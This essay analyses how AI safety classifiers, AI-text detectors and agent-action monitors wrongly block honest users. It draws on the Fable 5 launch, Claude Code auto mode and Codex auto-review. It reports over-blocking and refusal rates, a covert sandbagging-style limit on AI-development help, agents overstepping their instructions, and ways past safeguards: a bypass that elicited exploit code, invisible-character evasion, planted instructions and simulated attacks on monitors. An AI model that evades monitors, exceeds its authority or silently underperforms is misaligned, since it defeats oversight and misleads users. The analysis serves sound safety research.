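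The closest thing to a series is the monthly leaderboards described in *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), which run 11 to 14 humanizers on fixed texts and publish scores from five to seven commercial detectors. These scores could show whether detectors are catching up with humanizers, but the leaderboards don't record false accusations against human writers.

### When honest writing changes

A cap on false positives holds only for the kind of text used to set it. Shill and Nandi set nine research detectors to flag 1% of ordinary human documents, then altered the documents in ways a reader would barely notice or not see at all. When they inserted invisible characters, one detector flagged 98% of the human texts and another, Binoculars, flagged 62%. Stripping out the characters brought the first detector back to 1%. A more accurate version of a third detector flagged 99.9% of the altered human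 texts, while a weaker version flagged 2%. The experiment did not test the commercial products, but it shows how a detector can meet its promised error rate in a test and exceed it in use.

Many honest writers now use AI to polish their prose. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve human abstracts without giving it the full papers. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Whether these are wrongful rejections depends on whether the rules allow such editing. A student whose university allows it is an honest user, but is far more likely to be flagged than a cheat who runs a wholly AI-written essay through a humanizer.

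The two products also flagged 15% and 9% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 27% in theology but only 2% in chemistry. Some of the abstracts were probably written with AI, so nobody can say how many flags were wrong. The makers can be certain that text was written without AI only if it dates from 2022 or earlier. As writing changes, tests on that older text become a weaker guarantee that the detectors will accept new honest work.

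A cautious detector does not make the whole gatekeeper lenient either. In 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required people submitting position papers, which argue for a point of view, to write them substantially themselves. Pangram scored 28% of the submissions at 100%, meaning it flagged every section. The organisers then had it examine shorter sections, so that a little AI text would be less likely to get a longer human passage flagged. This cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 43% to 13%. According to NeurIPS (2026), the organisers chose their thresholds to minimise wrongful rejections, knowing this would let more AI text through.

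The organisers still rejected 178 papers, 18% of the total, without a normal right of appeal, and required proof that another 123 had followed the policy. For 79 of the 178, they combined a somewhat lower score with other grounds for suspicion, such as several submissions by the same sole author. In their tests on ten passages, Pangram had flagged none of the permitted uses of AI. That conflicts with the high rates Karr and colleagues found for light editing, perhaps because the organisers' test of proofreading allowed smaller changes. Appeals could have helped show which result applied to the rejected papers, but authors whose papers scored highest could not normally appeal.

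## Did attacks on AI safety classifiers lead to more blocking of legitimate users?

The makers of AI-text detectors seem to have let more AI text through to avoid accusing honest writers. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, made the opposite choice. It released a powerful new model with safety filters that it expected to block many harmless requests, because it feared what attackers could do with the model. Over the next five months it tightened the filters once, after researchers found a way around them, and loosened them three times.

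### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier is an automated system that checks requests to an AI model and the model's replies, and stops the answer if either looks dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage cybersecurity classifier. The first stage checks the model's internal activity in every conversation and picks out the conversations related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines those conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block.

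A block can mean a refusal or a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so they can block a user because of text someone else wrote.

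Refusals by the AI models themselves, without any classifier, explain little of the over-blocking here. When Anthropic switched off the extra classifiers and sent its models harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each refused fewer than 1%.

### Why block requests that are probably harmless?

Anthropic sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so they block many that the company considers probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this safety margin is needed because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests and some users deliberately trick them. The margin also limits the damage when somebody gets past the classifier, because a minor bypass (a "jailbreak" in AI research) may unlock only the harmless requests inside the margin, leaving the dangerous ones blocked.

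In the earlier model, a safety margin is a lower threshold. Some of that margin would make sense even if attackers never adapted, because classifiers also make ordinary mistakes. The rest guards against attackers who disguise their requests. Anthropic does not separate the two, so we can't tell how much of the margin is due to adaptive attackers.

The classifiers covered much less before the release of 2026's most capable models. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that it had long blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had no safeguard that blocked cybersecurity requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic set a much larger safety margin for cybersecurity than at any previous launch.

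### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, only to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model.

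Biology had the strictest rule. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company considered misuse in biology potentially catastrophic and expected skilled attackers to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. In terms of the mathematical model described earlier, mimicry keeps *d* low, and *M*, the harm from a miss, is enormous. When that model had a *d* of 1 and a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the least harmful rule rejected 96.5% of honest users.

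The fallback also reduces *R*, the harm from a wrongful rejection, because someone who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 loses less than someone who gets no answer. A gatekeeper that weighs wrongful rejections against wrongful acceptances will then tolerate more wrongful rejections.

Anthropic also wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", according to its launch announcement. Refining the biology classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The blogger thezvi defended the decision in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that without the broad classifiers, users would have had Opus for all their requests instead of about 5% of them. This is a good answer to the complaint that the launch left people worse off, but a weaker defence of any later tightening, which took away something users already had.

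### How often did the classifiers fire?

Anthropic estimated at launch that the classifiers would flag fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions they were right to flag. But when attackers are rare, most flags fall on honest users, so the wrongful-rejection rate is probably close to the overall rate.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks were distributed. Somebody who used Fable to draft contracts might never have triggered the classifiers, while a biology teacher could hardly avoid triggering them. The anonymous and undated *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives some idea of the difference. It tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test.

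| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered every question, but Fable's classifiers blocked some, including one about natural selection in giraffes. The classifiers blocked a larger share of school biology questions than of virology questions, although virology is the subject closest to the danger. This suggests that they were reacting to the topic more than to the risk.

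Overall, 43 of the 120 questions were blocked, or 36%, but that rate depends on the choice of subjects. Half of the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, and all 43 blocks fell in that half. The rates for individual subjects are also rough, because each subject had only 15 questions. All 15 school biology questions were blocked, but the true rate could be as low as about 80%. Still, the result agrees with Anthropic's statement that it had blocked almost all biology, and it is a rare measurement from outside the company.

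In that test, a block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus. Where the fallback did work, evaluators who didn't search the logs could mistake Opus's work for Fable's. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch in a separate log and not in the answer itself.

### A restriction that users could not see

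Within hours of the launch, researchers and developers were complaining about a different safeguard. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed, in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, that Fable would give deliberately weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

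The share was tiny, but honest users can't object to a restriction that is hidden from them. A researcher who gets a poor answer may blame the model or their own question and never learn that a safeguard caused it. Whoever runs the safeguard then receives no complaints and has no reason to look for mistakes.

By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. It then revised the system card to say that this safeguard no longer differed in nature from the others. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers "to respond to new threats". The spokesperson gave no figure, and it is unclear how many more honest requests the change caught. False positives might have increased because attackers can see when a visible safeguard blocks them, which makes the classifier easier to probe.

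Other critics thought all the safeguards were too strict. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy" in a post that otherwise praised the model.

### The suspension of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Most users did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

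Every honest user of Fable 5 was locked out for those 19 days, though people could still use the company's other models. This was by far the largest wrongful rejection in the case. It happened because the government limited who could use the model and the company had no way to check who qualified, not because of a classifier or threshold. Officials in California also stopped payments to large groups when they could not quickly tell who in the group was genuine.

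The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes the controls to this bypass.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and gave access to routine defensive work.

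The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion because it wanted the controls lifted. But the claim concerns named models that other people can test, so inventing it would have been risky. The claim also has an awkward consequence for the stricter classifier that followed.

### A stricter classifier for coding

By the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had worked with officials to train a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish the size of the increase.

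This is the clearest example in the case of the predicted effect. Somebody found a way past the detector, the gatekeeper tightened it in response, and by the gatekeeper's own account, the change blocked more honest users. Programmers who had nothing to do with the bypass lost some of the access they had in June.

The programmer paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned. An outside group that tests AI models found within a day that the model itself was unchanged. A classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

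The security gain is less clear, because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. An attacker who wanted only what the bypass had exposed could therefore get it from the fallback model. In the gatekeeper model described earlier, *M* was close to zero for these requests, so a gatekeeper that weighed only the harm of each error would have had little reason to become stricter.

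Better reasons for closing the gap are that attackers might have developed the technique to reach more dangerous abilities, and that fixing a known weakness early is ordinary practice in computer security. But the episode also shows a problem with safety margins. Anthropic created the margin so that small bypasses would do no harm, and by its account the margin worked. The government still treated a breach of the margin as a breach of the safeguards. If a developer must guard the margin as strictly as it guards against the dangerous requests themselves, it needs a second margin around the first, which would block more honest users.

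### The loosening from August to November

On 7 August Anthropic announced new biology safeguards. Over several weeks it had rewritten the rules for what its biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, retrained the classifier on examples based on the new rules, and checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research (research that can serve both medicine and weapons). In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

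Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand a lab result. The 85% figure greatly overstates the gain for virologists, because Fable still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cybersecurity safeguards interrupted the average Claude Code session about 60% less often than before. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 had not been allowed to do. Fable 5.1 was still not allowed to write code to exploit them or to search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

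Blocks fell again when Fable 5.2 arrived in November. Anthropic's early figures show about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The company considered the safeguards as robust as before.

If we can combine these figures, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 84% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, and biology blocks fell by about 91% from their level at launch. These estimates are rough because the tests covered different products. They also count all blocks, not only wrongful ones. Anthropic sometimes treats the two as the same, describing the 60% drop in September both as fewer false positives and as fewer interruptions of any kind.

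The number of blocks can fall without helping honest users, either because the classifier misses more attackers or because people whose work it kept blocking stop bringing that work to Fable. One test in the System Card avoids the second problem by using cybersecurity sessions from users of two older models. Anthropic had an AI model pick out the purely defensive sessions, then checked how often each set of classifiers would block them. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. In a separate test, Fable 5.1's classifiers still caught essentially all of the harmful examples.

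Together, the two tests suggest that the classifier had become better at telling defenders from attackers, which in the earlier model means a higher *d*. But Anthropic ran both tests, and a fixed set of harmful examples cannot adapt the way an attacker would.

The safeguards still hindered some ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well AI agents complete computing tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic noted that blocks and fallbacks had probably lowered Fable's results. According to paddo, none of the tasks involved cybersecurity, so the gap would mean worse results for honest users with no security benefit, although part of it may be chance.

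### Does the loosening refute one-way tightening?

By August, Anthropic was rejecting far fewer honest requests because it had better rules and a better-trained classifier. Attackers had not gone away. Anthropic still warned that capable groups would disguise dangerous biology as normal research, and Fable 5 was the same model as in June. The August change is good evidence that continuing pressure from attackers does not force a gatekeeper to keep getting stricter.

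The August change is limited counter-evidence, however. Anthropic had deliberately made the launch rule too broad and had promised from the start to narrow it, so blocking was easier to reduce than it would have been under a carefully chosen rule. In addition, the August change concerned biology, while the reported bypass concerned cybersecurity, so the change did not undo July's tightening.

Fable 5.1, available in September, is the better test. According to the System Card, its cybersecurity safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, before Amazon's report. So the increase that followed the bypass had disappeared within about two months. Anthropic had also begun to permit much of what the bypass had exposed. In June, the government imposed export controls after people got around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. By September,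 any user could ask Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

Over a longer period, the direction is less clear. Anthropic's classifiers blocked much more in November 2026 than they did at the time of Opus 4.6, which had no blocking safeguards for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards were also more likely to fire than those of Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model that was better at cyberattacks. This extra strictness came from the models' growing abilities, which raise *M* even if attackers learn nothing new.

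### Attackers, a bypass or the government?

| Date in 2026 | Effect on honest users | Most likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Almost all biology and many cybersecurity requests fell back | Expected attacks, a more capable model and a hurry to release it |
| 12 June to 1 July | Nobody could use Fable 5 | A government order after the reported bypass |
| 1 July | More routine coding was flagged | The reported bypass and pressure from the government |
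| 7 August | Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% | Better rules and retraining |
| 1 September | Cybersecurity interruptions fell by about 60% per session | A better classifier and a more permissive policy |
| 9 November | Blocks fell by about 55% compared with Fable 5.1 | Revised safeguards |

The expectation of attack restricted honest users more than any actual attack on Fable 5 did. Nobody had yet bypassed the public model when Anthropic chose its launch rules. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a bypass that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, without finding one. But Anthropic had good grounds for concern, because the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards such a bypass in a brief test. Like the gatekeeper in strategic classification, Anthropic moved first and tried to predict how people would respond.

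The bypass accounts for only the extra coding flags in July. It came from Amazon researchers who were testing the safeguards, not from attackers in the usual sense. The detector became stricter because they had shown it could be evaded, and Anthropic's account mentions no criminal who had used their technique.

It is difficult to say how much of July's tightening was due to the government. Anthropic had always expected bypasses and planned to update its classifiers as it learned of them, so it would probably have responded anyway. But it considered this bypass minor and was proposing to match its response to the severity of each one. Export controls on its newest model gave it a strong reason to block the reported technique almost completely and accept more false alarms. The nearest parallel is the Dutch response to the Bulgarian fraud, where a real breach led to political pressure and the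 tax authority went further than the breach required. The tax authority took years to correct its course, whereas Anthropic did so within months.

One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's mistakes were easy to notice. Fable's users received a notice when a classifier redirected them, and many complained in public. Anthropic also requires users to let it keep conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives, though eligible business customers could opt out from September. A developer can reread a blocked request and see that it was harmless, whereas a bank that refuses a loan can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Anthropic also risked losing paying customers if it blocked legitimate requests.

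### Other developers and the question of who pays

Anthropic's tests of the bypass, which allow only a limited comparison with competitors, showed that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do the work that Fable's classifiers were supposed to block. An honest programmer or an attacker whom Fable turned away could therefore have taken the task to another company. When competitors offer the same ability, a strict classifier protects the public less and loses its owner more business, which is a reason to loosen it. When only one model has an ability, a strict classifier protects the public more and loses less business, and Anthropic kept its safeguards tightest for abilities of this kind.

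We can't infer from this comparison how often OpenAI's or Moonshot AI's own safeguards block honest users, or from Anthropic's record how another developer would respond to a bypass. Anthropic itself reported every blocking rate in this case, except in the small test with exam questions.

Anthropic describes real attackers most directly when it discusses distillation. Before Fable's launch, it had identified large-scale attempts to copy its models, and it reports that such operations often use thousands of fake accounts. Partly in response to these kinds of attacks, it began to charge users for requests that a classifier for biology, distillation or AI development blocks before Fable has written anything. The charge, which is meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks", makes repeated testing of the classifiers expensive and doesn't require Anthropic to lower any threshold. Anthropic limits it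 to the categories where it finds the fewest false positives, but an honest biologist whom the classifier wrongly blocks still has to pay for the refusal and then separately for the answer from Opus.

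## Do the same pressures act on monitors that screen AI agents?

Fable 5's classifiers mostly decide whether a model may answer a request. An AI agent also edits files, runs commands and uses websites, and one task may take hundreds of actions. A monitor can approve or stop each one. By November 2026 this kind of monitoring was the standard setting for interactive sessions in Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

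### How a monitor stops an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor that screens the agent's actions in that mode. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go through unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them. Most other actions go to an AI model that compares them with what the user asked for and with a list of over twenty kinds of prohibited action. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flagged. If the second check also flags the action, the agent gets a refusal, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

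OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval only to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI model that approves or refuses these outside actions in place of the user. In the paper's example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model refused seven of the other 720. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

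When a monitor stops an agent that acted as instructed, most of the harm falls on the person whose task fails. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two monitors on 1,242 harmless sessions each. Tool-Guard never stopped an authorised action, but Policy-Guard stopped 322. It allowed 175 of them later, after a required step such as asking the user to confirm, but never allowed the other 147. Those 147 occurred in 101 sessions, 100 of which failed. Some of these sessions would have failed anyway, since 91 harmless sessions failed with no monitor. Under Policy-Guard, 174 failed.

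In Claude Code, a wrongful refusal also counts toward the limit on refusals. After three in a row or 20 in one session, decisions go back to the user, or the run ends if no user is present.

### Small errors over many actions

If a monitor wrongly stops a share *w* of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless task of *n* actions at least once is

1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ.

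If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of honest actions, independently of one another, and a single flag stops the task, it will stop 63% of honest tasks with 200 actions and over 99% of those with 1,000. To stop no more than 5% of the 200-action tasks, it could wrongly flag only about one action in 4,000.

A task can still succeed after being stopped once. At the rates in OpenAI's example, about 13% of 200-action tasks would have at least one action refused, but only about 6% would have to wait for the user.

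Real errors, however, tend to cluster in certain tasks, so they affect fewer tasks than independent errors would, but stop some of them repeatedly. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.5%, about one 200-action task in 40,000 would have three wrongful refusals in a row. But a monitor that has misread what the user authorised will probably refuse the next attempt too.

### Error rates in use and in tests

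Anthropic tested its monitor on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own staff. The first of the monitor's two checks wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together stopped 0.4%. The monitor missed 17% of a separate set of 52 actions in which an agent really had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

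OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been right, because users often approve requests without reading them. Both companies tested their monitors on their own employees' work, which may differ from their customers' work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, include a refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But if the monitor wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with only 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of a wrongful refusal. We can't tell from Gusto's figure how many of the refusals were right.

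Independent researchers found far more errors when they tested the same monitor on harder work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks with a clear aim but unclear limits, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a system where colleagues had jobs with similar names. The monitor stopped 22 of the 69 harmless actions it examined and let through 64 of 91 unauthorised ones. Of all harmless actions, examined or not, it stopped 9% when the task concerned a low-impact system and 35% when the system was high-impact. The earlier model predicts this difference even without an attacker, because a higher *M*, the harm from a miss, justifies a lower threshold.

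A safeguard's settings can matter just as much. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) fed 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions directly into a safeguard for agents. The default setting stopped 277 attacks and no legitimate actions, while the strictest setting stopped all 280 attacks but also 18 legitimate actions. Fourteen of those 18 errors came from a classifier trained on malicious instructions in text, not on actions such as writing a file or sending an email. Because the sample included only 50 legitimate actions, the true rate of such errors in the default setting could still be about 6%.

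Some detectors screen what an agent reads before it acts, including skill files, which are documents that users download to teach an agent a new kind of work. Criminals have published malicious skill files. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran three scanners on 1,500 real harmless files and 150 malicious ones written for the test. Their own scanner wrongly flagged 17 harmless files on average, mostly because of encoded text in ordinary documentation. SkillScanner wrongly flagged 261 and ClawVet 756.

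| Test | Harmless cases wrongly stopped or flagged | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code, staff's real work | 0.4% | 17% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: Codex, requests users had approved; invented dangerous actions | 0.9% | 10% |
| Ji and colleagues: Claude Code, ambiguous tasks | 32% | 70% |
| Fokou: default setting | 0% | 1% |
| Fokou: strictest setting | 36% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues: SkillGate | 1.1% | 23% |
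| Yang and colleagues: SkillScanner | 17% | 53% |
| Yang and colleagues: ClawVet | 50% | 11% |

It isn't always clear which refusals are wrongful. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policy into fixed rules for customer-service agents. In runs where the agent had passed its test, the rules would have refused 43 actions for an airline and 66 for a shop. An AI model that read the full policy classified about half of these as permitted (21 for the airline and 36 for the shop). But when the researchers checked all the refusals against an independent set of rules, every airline refusal and 96% of the shop refusals were consistent with it.

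### Why a threshold set on one kind of work fails on another

Claude Code's monitor stopped 0.4% of harmless actions in one test and 32% in another, and both figures may be right. The first test covered everyday programming, where few harmless actions look like dangerous ones. In the second, Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so harmless actions were easier to mistake for dangerous ones.

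Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, isolated this effect with probes, simple detectors that read an AI model's internal activity. He trained probes for five models to separate openly harmful requests from everyday ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful requests. The probes blocked 0% to 1.2% of 250 harmless requests from an existing test. He then tried 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. At the same thresholds, the probes blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests.

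The probes had mostly learned to recognise dangerous topics. Someone who analyses a malicious program after a break-in uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to spread it. Suppose that everyday users' suspicion scores average 0, as in the earlier model, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If honest security researchers' scores average 2, the same threshold flags 37% of them. These researchers resemble attackers even when no attacker is mimicking honest users. As with the detectors of AI-written text, capping the share of everyday users who are flagged doesn't protect the researchers.

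Choosing a new threshold on the matched pairs helped, but the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. Other types of probe wrongly blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on matched pairs for three of the models, the average error fell to between 4% and 11%. The models' activity therefore did distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, but the probes had not learned to use that distinction in their original training.

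Schwarz tested requests rather than actions, but monitors of agents make similar mistakes. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a monitor's false alarms clustered around sensitive-sounding tools and suspicious surroundings. In about a quarter of the false alarms, the agent had come across something suspicious and handled it safely.

### Which lessons from the welfare cases carry over?

Rare attackers cause the same problem for agent monitors as for benefit agencies. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a monitor has the error rates that Anthropic published. In a million actions, it stops 830 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so about five in six of its stops are wrong.

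The burden of proof also falls on the accused, as it did under Robodebt. Anthropic's monitor treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to clean up old branches (separate versions of a program's code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them. The user can usually settle the question in one sentence, whereas people sent Robodebt notices had to find old payslips. But the rule is harsher when an agent works overnight, because nobody is there to answer.

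Automatic penalties are a weaker pressure here, because an agent that is wrongly refused can usually just try again, and nobody ends up in debt. The exception is long, unattended work. At an error rate of 0.4%, a run of 5,000 harmless actions would have 20 wrongful refusals on average, enough for Claude Code to end it. OpenAI's Codex stops the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, so scattered mistakes don't add up indefinitely over a long run.

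Developers have no close equivalent of the savings targets, since they earn nothing from a refusal and may lose customers if their monitor gets in the way. The pressure to save money applies instead to checking what the monitor flags. SkillGate's first stage searches files for suspicious patterns at almost no cost, but on its own it flagged 27% of harmless files. Having an AI model review the flagged files cut this to 1.1%, but raised the number of malicious files that got through from 15 to about 35. A company that left out the second stage to save money would repeat, on a small scale, Robodebt's decision to do without officers.

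Wrongful refusals can still go unnoticed, even though software can log every action. An agent that meets a refusal may deliver a poorer result, and the user may never ask why. Some tests also overlook the harm. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) criticises an existing safety measure that marks agents down for exceeding their permissions but can't distinguish an agent that declined an authorised task from one that crashed. Two recipients' court cases helped to end Robodebt, but a wrongly stopped agent depends on its user to notice and complain.

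Appeals work much better than in the welfare cases. A Codex user can pick a refused action from a list and approve one retry in seconds, while objections to the Dutch fraud register took eight months on average. But OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer takes the user's approval into account and can still refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. In Claude Code, users can't approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, unless they leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

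### When users stop reading the warnings

A weakness of quick appeals is that the user who decides them may approve everything. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user about each risky action, and users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the actions were harmless, so that approval rate could be reasonable. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they read plans more carefully.

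Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a programming session, and only 13.6% of them refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The monitor stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real programmer. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its monitor did better. The 89% figure applies only to obvious dangers. In Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, the monitor stopped just 30% of the unauthorised actions it examined.

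Smaller studies also found that people approve requests out of habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts, and three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. Letting people write their own rules didn't solve the problem in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Most of the participants' rules required the agent to ask each time, and users had approved 133 of the 148 agent actions that went too far.

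Other users turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval.

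A monitor that raises too many alarms can let more dangerous actions through. Suppose a strict monitor flags 99% of dangerous actions and asks the user about each one, but raises so many false alarms that the user refuses only 5% of the dangerous actions it flags. Together they stop about 5% of all dangerous actions. If a more lenient monitor flags 80% but leaves the user alert enough to refuse 17% of those, together they stop about 14%. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid wrongful stops. Benefit agencies never had this reason, because Dutch parents couldn't switch off the tax authority's checks.

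### A cheap second look and a shared mistake

A monitor can sometimes test an agent's action before deciding whether to allow it. The monitor in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first runs a command in an isolated copy of the project and records what it changes. An AI model then approves the command or restores the previous state. The trial run helps because the same command may delete only temporary files in one project and the whole program in another.

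The researchers wrote 102 tasks with a hidden danger and gave each one a harmless twin that used the same command. An AI reviewer that couldn't see a command's results wrongly stopped 62% of the twins. When it could see the results from a trial run, it wrongly stopped 1% and still blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks. The trial run added about a fifth of a cent to the cost of a task. It can't undo a message that has already left the computer. The researchers also did not test attackers who knew about the trial run, and a program could behave well during it and do its damage later.

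A monitor's mistakes also spread further than an official's, because thousands of agents may share the same monitor. The classifier behind 14 of Fokou's wrongful stops gave the highest confidence score each time, so it would probably stop other agents sending similar emails too. Robodebt's averaging rule also caused harm by repeating one error across many cases. But a correction to a shared monitor reaches every agent at once.

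### Have attackers made these monitors stricter?

Most of the dangers these monitors are meant to stop involve no attacker. Anthropic tuned its monitor mainly to catch agents that take too much initiative or make honest mistakes. But attackers also plant instructions in web pages and files to hijack agents, and defending against this can harm honest users even if the threshold doesn't change.

Anthropic hides the contents of files and web pages from its monitor so that text planted in them can't influence it. It also hides the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong. As a result, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. Fokou's safeguard withholds context from its AI reviewer for a similar reason, and that reviewer made the other four of the 18 wrongful stops. In the earlier model,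 hiding useful evidence lowers *d*, which measures how well the detector separates attackers from honest users. The loss may be small for Anthropic's monitor, because it did worse at catching overeager agents when it saw the extra text.

Anthropic has also strengthened its monitor after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, simulated attacks and found some that got past it. Anthropic mainly gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of the simulated attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Better information need not harm honest users, but Anthropic did not publish the rate of wrongful stops before and after the change.

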